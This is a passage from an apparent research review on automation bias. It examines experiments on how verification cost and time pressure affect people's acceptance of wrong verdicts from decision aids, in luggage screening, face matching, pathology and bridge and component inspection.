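A 2008 experiment varied the cost of an error and the cost of verification separately. Sixteen people aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers measured how often participants agreed with the aid without counting for themselves. As the cost rule predicts, participants relied on the aid less when the cost of an error was higher, but overall they used it too little. The younger group adjusted more to the changing costs.

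Participants also relied on the aid more when checking was easy. This is odd, because people should check more and accept less when checking is easier. The experiment had only 32 participants, so its result is weak evidence against larger experiments that found the expected pattern.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with a total of 731 online participants. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible ones, and a simulated AI system suggested an exit. Its suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The main measure was how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

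When the system showed only a suggested exit, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). In some conditions, the system also highlighted its proposed route. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the route. In large mazes (50 by 50), where following the route is much easier than solving the maze, highlighting led participants to accept fewer wrong exits. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes.

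Participants accepted more wrong exits when they saw the same route as a written list of steps ("left, up, right" and so on) than when they saw it as a highlighted line. The list was no better than a suggestion alone. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits, though this result is based on only about 45 decisions.

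In the fourth experiment, 114 participants working on large mazes earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted wrong exits less often when the bonus was higher. Highlighting the route had a larger effect, estimated at 2.47 compared with 0.93 for the bonus. In the last experiment, participants could give up pay for a version that was easier to check. On average, they gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for the highlighted route than for the written one.

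These results are good evidence that making a check easier leads people to check more. They apply less directly to inspection, because the highlighted route exposed every error the system made. On a photograph of a bridge, a coloured patch shows the inspector where to look for a false alarm, but a missed crack has no patch, so checking for misses still means searching the whole picture.

Correcting the machine can also take effort after the check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this in the experiment with 2,784 people that the International AI Safety Report cites. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures and the errors themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had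 to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

The participants who had to type a correction reported fewer errors, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they were right slightly more often (68 percent compared with 66 percent), but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. The extra step therefore seems to have made participants less willing to report an error, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Having to find the right value may also have shown some participants that the original figure was correct.

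Whether such a shift does harm depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Requiring a correction could be useful when wrongly rejecting an item is much worse than missing a defect, but it would be dangerous for a load-bearing girder. A form makes misses more likely if an inspector can accept "sound" with one click but has to enter measurements and a written reason to overturn it.

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, which favours people inclined to doubt the machine. Suppose sceptics catch an extra 10 percent of the wrong figures and reject an extra 10 percent of the correct ones. With four wrong figures in seven, their accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points. If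 only 0.5 percent of figures were wrong, it would fall by 9.9 points. Sceptics might still be the better choice where misses have very serious consequences, but the experiment doesn't show that they would be more accurate in ordinary inspection.

Early experience with the machine had no clear effect. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half, yet the two groups treated the remaining seven similarly. This differs from the pasteurisation plant, where faults reduced trust over several trials. One explanation is that participants could learn from the wrong figures only if they noticed them, and many errors were hard to see. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits had changed, but only 31 percent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

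### How fast the machine answers

How quickly a machine answers can affect whether people rely on it, separately from how long a check takes. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) that people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when they took longer to appear, and were less willing to rely on them. When the predictions came from other people, slower ones seemed more accurate.

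In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park and colleagues found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy more correctly when it answered slowly, possibly because waiting gave them time to form their own view before they saw the machine's. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a delay can lower trust in general and still help people tell good answers from bad ones.

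Under the cost rule, the speed of an answer should affect whether an inspector accepts it only if speed indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The delay in inspection software often depends on the processor, the size of the photograph or the internet connection on site, which have little to do with whether there is a crack. An inspector therefore has little reason to trust a verdict more because it appeared instantly.

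A slow machine also takes up the user's time. Kirlik's helicopter pilots could reasonably avoid an autopilot that took 8 seconds to switch on, and an inspector may decide to look at the girder instead of waiting for the software. The inspector would then use the slow machine less without believing it is less accurate. To separate the effect of lost time from that of doubts about accuracy, researchers could vary the machine's delay while keeping the total time per item the same.

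### How these choices compare with the cost rule

In the bonus experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, about one suggestion in four was wrong. A perfect check was therefore worth 12.5 cents on average when a correct answer earned 50 cents, and a quarter of a cent when it earned 1 cent. The standard pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If participants valued their time at that rate, a perfect check was worth roughly 38 seconds of it with the high bonus and less than one second with the low bonus.

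Vasconcelos and colleagues count every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, but by the cost rule, accepting suggestions unchecked was reasonable when only 1 cent was at stake. People who checked anyway may have wanted to do the job properly or enjoyed the puzzle, as a few participants said they did. The experiment shows that people respond to rewards in the direction the rule predicts, but it is not evidence of automation bias caused by speed.

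In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus made no clear difference. The most accurate 10 percent of participants received £0.75 each, an average of 7.5 pence per participant, or less than a penny per table. Participants already spent 48 seconds on a typical table, and such a small reward was unlikely to make them spend much longer. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, with the difficulty of the task limiting their accuracy.

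In some settings, people also respond sensibly to task difficulty. A harder task usually makes a check longer and less likely to succeed, so the cost rule favours accepting the machine's decision more often. In the three experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate the algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own accuracy. Participants ignored the algorithm on easier tasks and relied on it on harder ones. Knowing both accuracies may have helped them avoid the disuse that Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found. When participants had more chances to learn about the algorithm, they relied on it more, but they also experimented more with its recommendations and verified them more.

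Zhang and colleagues cite a visual search experiment in which people were more likely to use an aid on tasks labelled as difficult, whether or not they were. When these tasks also carried higher rewards, people relied more on themselves. An inspector who insists on deciding personally because a bridge is important may make it less safe. The serious consequences of an error are a reason to use whichever method, or combination of methods, misses least, and on a hard task that may well be the machine.

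Ignoring a machine can take time too. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions, students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, or with an aid that was right only half the time and so gave no information. They answered more slowly with the uninformative aid than alone, so they didn't manage to ignore it completely. The better aid did not speed them up either, and they were slower when a suggestion was wrong. An employer estimating the cost of a machine should therefore include the time people spend considering its suggestions.

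Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the analysis because, on difficult shapes, they were right less than half the time when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the four weren't engaging with the task, but people who simply followed the aid would get the same result. The exclusion may therefore have removed the participants most prone to automation bias, and similar rules in other experiments could make that bias look smaller than it is.

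In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than a good inspection system would be. This matters because people judge the value of checking partly from their own recent experience. In four laboratory experiments published in 2016, people checked too little when most checks left them worse off, even if checking was worthwhile on average. They also checked too much when most checks brought a reward, even if checking left them worse off on average. A model in which people rely on a small sample of past checks reproduced both patterns.

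Inspectors who work with a reliable machine are likely to check too little, because nearly every check finds nothing. In the earlier cost example, a 10-minute check found a defect in about one of every 286 items. An inspector who judges by the last 20 checks has a 93 percent chance of remembering no defects. Yet if a miss costs $50,000, each check prevents an average loss of $175 and costs about $19.

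Making the check quicker may not be enough to change this, since inspectors may still skip a two-minute check if it almost never finds anything. In the last of the four experiments, raising the chance that a check would lead to the best outcome increased checking far more than making checks cheaper did.

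## Experiments on time pressure and acceptance of wrong verdicts

Time pressure makes people less accurate whether or not a machine is helping them, so a higher error rate under a deadline doesn't by itself show that they accept more wrong verdicts. To test for that, researchers have to look at items the machine gets wrong, and compare people's errors with and without the machine and with and without the deadline. The error rates in this table are invented.

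| Errors on items that the machine gets wrong | Ample time | Deadline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the machine | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| People with the machine, if haste only makes them worse overall | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| People with the machine, if haste also makes them accept more wrong verdicts | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

Suppose people make more errors under a deadline, and that with ample time, seeing a wrong verdict from a machine adds 10 percentage points to their error rate. If it still adds 10 points under the deadline, the deadline has made people worse at the task but no easier to mislead. If it adds 25 points, the deadline has also made them easier to mislead. Statisticians call the 15-point difference an interaction, because the effect of the deadline depends on whether people see the wrong verdict.

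Overall accuracy can hide the fact that people under a deadline accept far more wrong verdicts than they would with ample time. Suppose the machine is right on 90 percent of items, and people under the deadline make errors on 10 percent of those items and 60 percent of the rest. Their total error rate is 15 percent, compared with 35 percent without the machine.

### Luggage screening under a deadline

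In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Everyone did half the task alone and half with an automatic aid that was right 85 percent of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags. After a 0.2-second glimpse of the whole image, participants uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag a person had searched.

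The group with 10 seconds was right on 90.4 percent of bags and the group with 5 seconds on 83.7 percent. Most of the extra errors seemed to be misses. Running out of time counted as a verdict of "no threat", which may explain some of them. The aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 percent, but it didn't clearly change the deadline's effect on accuracy, response times or the area searched.

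The aid did change how people searched. When they had the aid, they stopped searching sooner on bags without a weapon, and one participant never searched those bags while it was on. The shorter deadline also cut the search of these bags short, but there was no sign that it strengthened the aid's effect.

This is evidence against a large increase in dependence on the aid, but it can't rule out a small one, because 45 people in two groups is a small sample for detecting an interaction. Rieger and colleagues also didn't report results separately for right and wrong verdicts. Each participant encountered only two weapons that the aid had missed, too few to show whether time pressure made people more likely to accept such misses.

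The hurried group might have done better by relying on the aid more. The aid missed one weapon in 30, while the group missed about 15 percent. If the group had followed every verdict, it would have avoided most of its misses with about the same overall accuracy, but it would have stopped more than a quarter of the harmless bags.

### When a reliable machine makes up for haste

Earlier experiments found that people depended more on automation under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automatic aid. Those short of time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

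Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related 2009 experiment in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it did. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

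When people follow a reliable aid more often, they accept more of its wrong verdicts, even if the total number of errors falls. Suppose an aid is right on 950 of 1,000 items, and a person with ample time is right on 70 percent when deciding alone. If the person follows the aid on a random half of the items, they accept about 25 wrong verdicts and make about 150 errors of their own. If a deadline reduces their own accuracy to 60 percent and leads them to follow the aid on 90 percent of the items, they accept 45 wrong verdicts and make 40 errors of their own, so the total falls from about 175 to 85.

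The harm that Rice and colleagues found with an unreliable aid could come from people accepting more of its wrong verdicts. It could also come from searching in a hurry, which makes people worse at spotting targets whatever the aid's verdict.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, examined wrong verdicts separately. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants first answered on their own, which provided a baseline, then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right on 92.3 percent of pairs.

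The published averages imply that first answers were right on 67.6 percent of pairs after 10 seconds of viewing and on 62.8 percent after 2 seconds. Final answers were right on 79.8 and 77.6 percent, respectively. Shorter viewing therefore lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points without the machine and by 2.2 points with it.

People also changed their answers more often after the shorter look, on 17.7 percent of pairs compared with 14.8 percent. Most of this increase probably occurred because participants and the system disagreed more often. Wrong first answers were about 15 percent more common after 2 seconds than after 10, and because the system is nearly always right, its answers differed from the participants' more often. Changed answers were about 20 percent more common, so a greater willingness to accept the system's answer can explain little of the increase. Hua and colleagues also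 note that hurried participants had more opportunity to change their minds.

When the system was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers at every viewing time, because people gave up correct answers to agree with it. The loss in percentage points did not differ clearly between viewing times (p = 0.29). As a share of initial accuracy, the loss was 31 percent after 10 seconds, 45 percent after 5 and 44 percent after 2. These shares are only weak evidence that haste increased the loss, because the system was wrong on just two pairs at each viewing time and the share lost was no larger after 2 seconds than after 5.

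When the system was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 33 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent for those who had been definite. Participants' confidence was much the same at all three viewing times, which suggests that time pressure does not work by making people less sure of themselves.

The photographs had disappeared by the time the system's verdict appeared, so participants could not check it. They could take as long as they liked to respond, so accepting the verdict saved no time. The experiment therefore tests whether people rely on a machine more after a poor look at a photograph, not whether they accept its verdicts to finish sooner.

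Rieger and Manzey studied the same problem in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, using a simulated medical search for target letters. In a medical search task, Hua and colleagues report that a highly reliable aid reduced the harm done by time pressure, and that people using it searched the images less when time was short. This suggests that they depended more on the aid, and searching less is also how a defect missed by the machine would get through.

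### Experts estimating tumour cells

Unlike the luggage and face studies, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested specialists. The 28 participants all worked with tissue samples, and nearly all were pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside the image. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

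The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. They counted a case of automation bias when a specialist's first estimate, made without the AI system, was right, but the system's estimate and the specialist's second estimate were both wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7 percent), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

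Time pressure may have made the specialists easier to mislead even though the counts were equal. The 7 percent is a share of all estimates, but a case can arise only where the specialist was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Specialists working alone were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 13.6 without it. If they were also right about the 25 percent line less often under the countdown, they had fewer correct judgements to give up, and the same 19 cases would be a larger share of those judgements.

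The 7 percent may also include changes that the AI system did not cause. Nobody made a second estimate from the images without the system, and two specialists looking at the same tissue often disagree substantially. A specialist who put a sample at 27 percent one week might well put it at 23 percent two weeks later.

Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They measured severity as the distance between the final estimate and the true value, which averaged 19.4 points in the 19 cases without the countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with it. They reported these figures as a description, without a statistical test. The difference of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance, because individual cases varied so widely that it is only about 1.3 times its standard error, even if each case counts as independent.

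A second measure recorded how far specialists moved from their first estimate towards the AI system's. A specialist who started at 20 percent, saw the AI system's estimate of 40 percent and ended at 30 percent would score 0.5. Over all images, the average score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically clear difference. But any change between the two rounds raises the score, even one away from the advice. A specialist who went from 20 percent to 10 percent after seeing the same advice would score 0.25. If time pressure only made estimates more erratic, the score could therefore still rise without any greater reliance on the AI system.

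The specialists usually kept to their own judgement. They moved 67 of 560 estimates across the 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI system, and 29 of those changes corrected a mistake.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias, meaning the acceptance of a wrong estimate from the AI system because it resembles one's own mistake. Their data appear to come from the same experiment, with identical reliance scores. They examined final estimates that were wrong in the same direction as both the specialist's first estimate and the AI system's. Among these, for each extra point between the first estimate and the AI system's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI system's.

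Someone who always averaged the two estimates would produce a similar result, so the researchers also compared how much weight specialists gave each one. When the two were within 15 points of each other and wrong in the same direction, the AI system's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the specialist's own 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Specialists also felt more confident when the estimates were close, but closeness is a poor guide to accuracy if the AI system and the specialist tend to make the same mistakes.

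Time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias. The figure, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Hurried specialists may have followed the AI system a little more, regardless of what they had first thought. But the difference is small, and the researchers did not test it directly.

### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a task in which accepting the machine's answer could save time. Online participants played doctors, using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens and treating as many as they could in 20 minutes. Each alien had one best medicine and one that worked less well. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the less effective one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. It scored 70 percent, with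 the less effective medicine earning half a point.

Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one counting down the session and the other a suggested 60 seconds per alien. In the first experiment, 159 people worked in 5-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. When the recommendation came at the start, they agreed with 51 percent of the faulty recommendations (wrong or suboptimal) without the clocks and 56 percent with them, which was not a clear difference. But many people kept up the faster pace after the clocks were removed, so the blocks without clocks were not a clean comparison.

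In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore had each of the 316 participants work either with or without the clocks throughout. Agreement with faulty recommendations rose from 41 to 59 percent under time pressure (p = 0.008). Participants also took an average of 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. The score of people with the AI system fell only from 77 to 74 percent, while that of people without it fell from 66 to 51 percent.

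This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a deadline makes people accept more wrong verdicts, but the researchers did not report how often people without the AI system chose the same faulty medicines. About half of the faulty recommendations were for a medicine that worked, and a hurried person might settle for that medicine unaided. Some of the 18-point rise, perhaps much of it, may therefore come from haste rather than from accepting the AI system's recommendations.

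People who accepted many faulty recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to accept many in the next ten, with or without the clocks. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted how many a person accepted.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how well people did, how good the machine was and what happened to wrong verdicts. Each arrow goes from the result with more time to the result with less.

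| Study | People's own performance | Machine alone | Acceptance of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 90% → 84% correct (with and without the aid combined) | 85% correct | No separate figure |
| Hua and colleagues, faces | 68% → 63% correct | 92% correct | Initial accuracy falls by 31% → 44%, no clear difference |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Off by 13.6 → 15.3 points | Highly accurate on about half the images | 7% → 7% of all estimates |
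| Swaroop and colleagues, second puzzle experiment | Score of 66% → 51% | Score of 70% | 41% → 59% of faulty recommendations |

Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found more dependence on the machine because their deadlines were much tighter. A person who has no time to search has little except the machine's verdict to rely on. This may well explain the results of Rice and colleagues, but not the others. The luggage screeners had half as much time under pressure, and the puzzle solvers took roughly half as long, yet only the puzzle solvers clearly accepted more wrong answers. In the face study, cutting the time from 5 seconds to 2 made no difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts.

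The machine's reliability does not explain the pattern by itself either. Rice and colleagues found that whether dependence helped or hurt depended on how reliable the machine was. But the AI system in the puzzle experiment gave the best answer only 60 percent of the time, and people still agreed with its faulty answers more under time pressure.

The machine's accuracy compared with that of a person working alone fits the results better. The luggage screeners were more accurate than the aid when they had 10 seconds and about as accurate when they had 5, so relying on it more would have done little for their overall accuracy. For the puzzle solvers, the AI system's lead over unaided people grew from 4 points to 19 under time pressure. The face-recognition system was far more accurate than the participants even when they had plenty of time. The smaller benefit that Tunstall and Rice found for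 easy targets is also consistent with this explanation, because people can find those without much help. The explanation is still tentative because there are so few experiments and they differ in many other respects.

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether advice comes before or after the person's own inspection. In the luggage study, the verdict appeared before the search and stayed around the image. Two other luggage-screening experiments compared advice given before and after inspection, allowing people 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. When the advice came first, people did worse in the shorter time with or without the aid. When it came after their own inspection, only people working without the aid did worse in the shorter time. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

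Swaroop and colleagues had one group answer first and then see the recommendation. Under time pressure, this group's agreement with faulty recommendations rose from 36 to 44 percent, compared with a rise from 41 to 59 percent when the recommendation came first. Answering first took longer, 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. The pathologists had also made their own estimates, but two weeks earlier. In the second round they saw the AI system's estimate together with the image, so their situation was closer to seeing the recommendation first.

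A deadline can also apply to different stages of the work. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people made a first decision, saw the AI system's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Shortening the time for the first decision did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and shortening the time for revision usually reduced it, presumably because keeping one's own answer was then quickest. If so, people in a hurry may favour whichever answer takes the least work, which would be the AI's answer only if they haven't already formed their own.

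Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that planners in a missile-planning simulation used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change their strategies for solving the problem. Their greater use of the automation is weak evidence about whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### Whether hurried acceptance is a bias

The puzzle experiment allows a rough calculation of whether the time saved was worth the extra errors. At 76 seconds per puzzle and a score of 77 percent, a person gains about 12.2 points in 20 minutes and loses about 3.6. At 41 seconds and 74 percent, the person gains about 21.7 and loses about 7.6. Working faster gains 9.5 more points and loses 4 more, so it was better unless losing a point mattered at least 2.4 times as much as gaining one.

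The participants were not told how serious it was to mistreat an alien. The best performer in each condition received a $3 bonus, and the instructions stressed both accuracy and the number of patients. Given this, accepting more faulty recommendations looks like a sensible response to time pressure. It would be a bad response if a mistake could make a bridge collapse, but the experiment doesn't show that people would behave the same way in that case.

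Participants in the face study would have been more accurate if they had accepted more of the system's verdicts. Someone who always agreed with the system would have been right on 92.3 percent of pairs, though they would have missed all of its errors. After a 2-second look, participants were right on 77.6 percent. Most of the difference came from disuse, meaning that they overruled correct verdicts.

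These experiments give good evidence that time pressure makes people worse at finding things, and fair evidence that it can make them rely more on a machine that outperforms them. They give only limited evidence that people accept more wrong verdicts as a result. None shows that people accept more wrong verdicts than the time saved justifies, because none assigned a value to both a minute of work and an accepted error.

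An experiment could measure speed-driven automation bias by paying people for each item they finished and charging them a stated amount for each wrong verdict they let through. It would need a group working without the machine and enough wrong verdicts to measure acceptance reliably. The cost rule would predict how much acceptance should rise when time became more valuable, and any rise beyond that would be the bias.

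### From bags and tissue to bridges and track

Luggage screening is fairly similar to one kind of infrastructure inspection, in which a person at a desk reviews photographs that software has marked. In both, the person searches a cluttered image for something that may not be there, with a verdict already on the screen. An inspector with several thousand drone photographs to review could plausibly have a deadline of a few seconds per image.

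The luggage experiment differs from real inspection most in how often there is something to find. Half of the bags contained a weapon, while an inspector may look at hundreds of photographs that show no defect for each one that does. Time pressure shortened the search mainly on bags without a weapon, and most of an inspector's photographs likewise contain nothing to find. Time pressure could therefore do more harm in inspection than in the laboratory, although the experiment can't show how much more.

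In each half of the experiment, Rieger and colleagues put 70 percent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well regardless of location. With 5 seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when a weapon was outside that quarter. An inspector in a hurry may likewise check the joints and bearings where cracks usually form and miss a crack in the middle of a span.

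Estimating tumour cells is more like rating the condition of a whole bridge deck. The answer lies on a scale, experts disagree, and a small change can cross a threshold that has consequences, as with the bridge rated 4 by the software and 5 in the official record. The pathologists seldom moved their estimates across such a threshold to agree with the AI system, so experienced bridge inspectors may also keep to their own ratings. But unlike a pathologist with a single image, an inspector at the bridge can walk over and tap the concrete.

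Deadlines also work differently outside the laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually have a volume of samples to get through, not a time limit for each one. Inspectors are in a similar position when a lane has to reopen at five o'clock or a train is due. They can spend ten minutes on one doubtful girder and skip twenty that look sound, which a fixed time limit per item would prevent. This freedom could protect the items that most need checking, or it could lead inspectors to skip every item that the machine has passed.

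## Trials with bridges, concrete, engine parts and other inspection tasks

Inspecting a bridge or an aircraft wing involves collecting data, by climbing the structure, flying a drone or moving a probe over the surface, and then judging what the data mean. Machines can shorten both steps, but the risk that people will accept a wrong verdict arises only in the second.

### Time on site and time spent judging

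The US Department of Transportation's *On-Site Time for Bridge Inspection with Automated System Utilizing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022) summarises a project at two bridges in Colorado. Drones photographed the bridges, and software identified the defects, measured them and placed them on a 3D model. The researchers estimated that a traditional inspection would take two weeks on site and a drone inspection two hours, with correspondingly shorter lane closures.

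The time saving comes from the drone rather than the software, since a person could examine the same photographs by eye after the same two hours on site. The automatic image processing took more computing time than the existing methods, although it can run overnight. The figures compare only time, so they don't show whether the drone inspection found as many defects as two weeks of close access, during which an inspector can touch and tap the concrete.

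Robots have made data collection fast in aircraft manufacturing. In *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) report that a robot takes about 40 minutes to scan the wing cover of a midsize airliner with ultrasound. An inspector then needs about as long to examine the data if the part is sound, and an extra hour or more if it has defects. Software analysed the data from two smaller carbon-fibre samples in 94 and 57 seconds. Its three AI models examined different views of the data and together identified the 36 defects built into the samples.

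Suppose similar software could analyse a whole wing cover in 5 minutes. If nobody looked at the data again, the total time for a sound part would fall from 80 minutes to 45. If an inspector still examined all the data, it would rise to 85, so the time saved at this stage comes largely from skipping the full manual check. Checking only the places the software had marked would keep most of the saving, but it would not find the defects the software had missed.

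### Finding cracks with and without AI

In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a system meant for nuclear plants, where radiation limits how long people can stay. Six people steered a small wheeled robot around an enclosure hung with printed pictures of cracked and intact concrete. They had three minutes to count the cracks on the robot's video feed. Each person did this once with the plain video and once with green boxes around the cracks detected by YOLOv8, an object-detection model from 2023 that the researchers trained on 500 images.

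Average accuracy rose from 60 percent without the boxes to 90 percent with them, and all six participants improved. Kim and colleagues ran no statistical test, but if the boxes had made no difference, all six would have improved by chance about once in 64 times, so the improvement is probably real for this task. It may be smaller for someone working at a desk, because these participants had to drive the robot while they searched.

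The experiment provides little evidence about wrong verdicts. Kim and colleagues calculated accuracy from the total number of cracks each person reported, so someone who missed two cracks and counted two harmless marks would still get the total right. They also didn't separate the cracks the model had marked from those it had missed, so the results wouldn't show whether the boxes drew attention away from unmarked cracks.

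Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 10. With the boxes, mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2. The feeling of being rushed fell from 7.5 to 4.1, even though both runs lasted three minutes. Frustration hardly changed (5.0 and 4.8), partly because of false alarms and a slight delay in the display.

*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) describes a University of Iowa experiment in which participants inspected a simulated bridge by drone, either alone or with an AI system that was 80 percent accurate. The researchers looked for signs that a participant was about to miss something, such as lower vigilance or inefficient scanning. The signs linked to errors depended on whether participants had the AI system, so the scanning habits inspectors learn in manual inspection may not be the best ones for checking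 an AI system's results.

These associations between a person's state and their errors don't establish that the AI system caused anyone to miss more cracks, but they may have a practical use. In a related dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance*, Dalilian (2024) trained neural networks on brain activity, eye movements and drone-controller inputs to predict when an inspector would fail to detect a crack.

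One person may also have to supervise several drones. In simulated inspections with two drones, each with its own AI system, operators trusted the pair less and reported a higher workload when the AI was less reliable. They also made more errors in two of the experiments, but another showed no clear difference. Fatigue lowered trust and raised workload without clearly affecting errors. Workload ratings, including those in the nuclear-concrete experiment, are therefore a poor substitute for counting misses.

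### How well people inspect without a machine's verdict

In *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026), eight people had 15 minutes to inspect a simulated bridge and covered 58 to 85 percent of it. Each person's images captured 13 to 18 defects, while their gaze data included 17 to 23. Some people therefore probably looked at defects they did not document, though a person can look at a crack without noticing it.

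A machine that marks defects could help with both problems by covering parts of the bridge that the person did not reach and pointing out defects that they looked at but didn't record.

Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, tested 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers from an engine maintenance shop. Each person judged photographs of 12 compressor blades, once dirty and once clean. Accuracy was 86.8 percent on clean blades and 66.8 percent on dirty ones. The inspectors were not clearly more accurate than the others, but expertise affected how long people took.

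Eight of the 12 blades were defective, so someone who rejected every blade would have been right 66.7 percent of the time. Participants may not have done this on the dirty blades, but the overall figure doesn't show how many defective blades they missed.

In the cost model, washing a blade raises the whole detection curve. An employer comparing software with manual inspection should therefore also consider whether better-prepared parts would improve the results of either one, since dirt could cause errors in camera inspection as well as manual inspection.

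Other manual inspections have shown similar or lower detection rates. Aust and colleagues list rates of 52 percent for highway bridges, 53 percent for underwater structures and pipelines, and 68 percent for aircraft fuselages. The tasks and defects differed too much to rank the industries.

### Correcting a machine's report

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied a manual check of a complete machine report. Non-destructive testing means examining a part without damaging it. The method used here was eddy current testing, which detects defects in metal by how they disturb electric currents. Experts in an earlier risk analysis had rated this method less open to human failure than others because they believed its analysis software was reliable. Bertović wanted to know what would happen when such software made mistakes.

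Sixty-eight trainees in materials testing received seven images of a weld from a container for spent nuclear fuel, along with a report that software had supposedly produced. The images contained 36 defects. Bertović had prepared the report and planted seven errors in it: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees had to find and correct any errors.

On average, the trainees failed to correct 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false alarms, which is slightly more than half of the seven planted errors. Every trainee left at least one uncorrected. They also introduced new errors by changing correct entries.

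| | Machine's report | After the manual check (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects, out of 36 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.8 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.5 |

The manual check removed about one miss and half a false alarm, but it added nearly three sizing errors. Leaving the false alarms aside, the check improved the report only if missing a defect was at least three times as harmful as getting a size wrong. It may well be, but a sizing error can also be dangerous if it makes a serious crack look small enough to leave alone. Bertović suggests that some trainees may have misunderstood the measuring task, in which case better training could prevent many of these errors.

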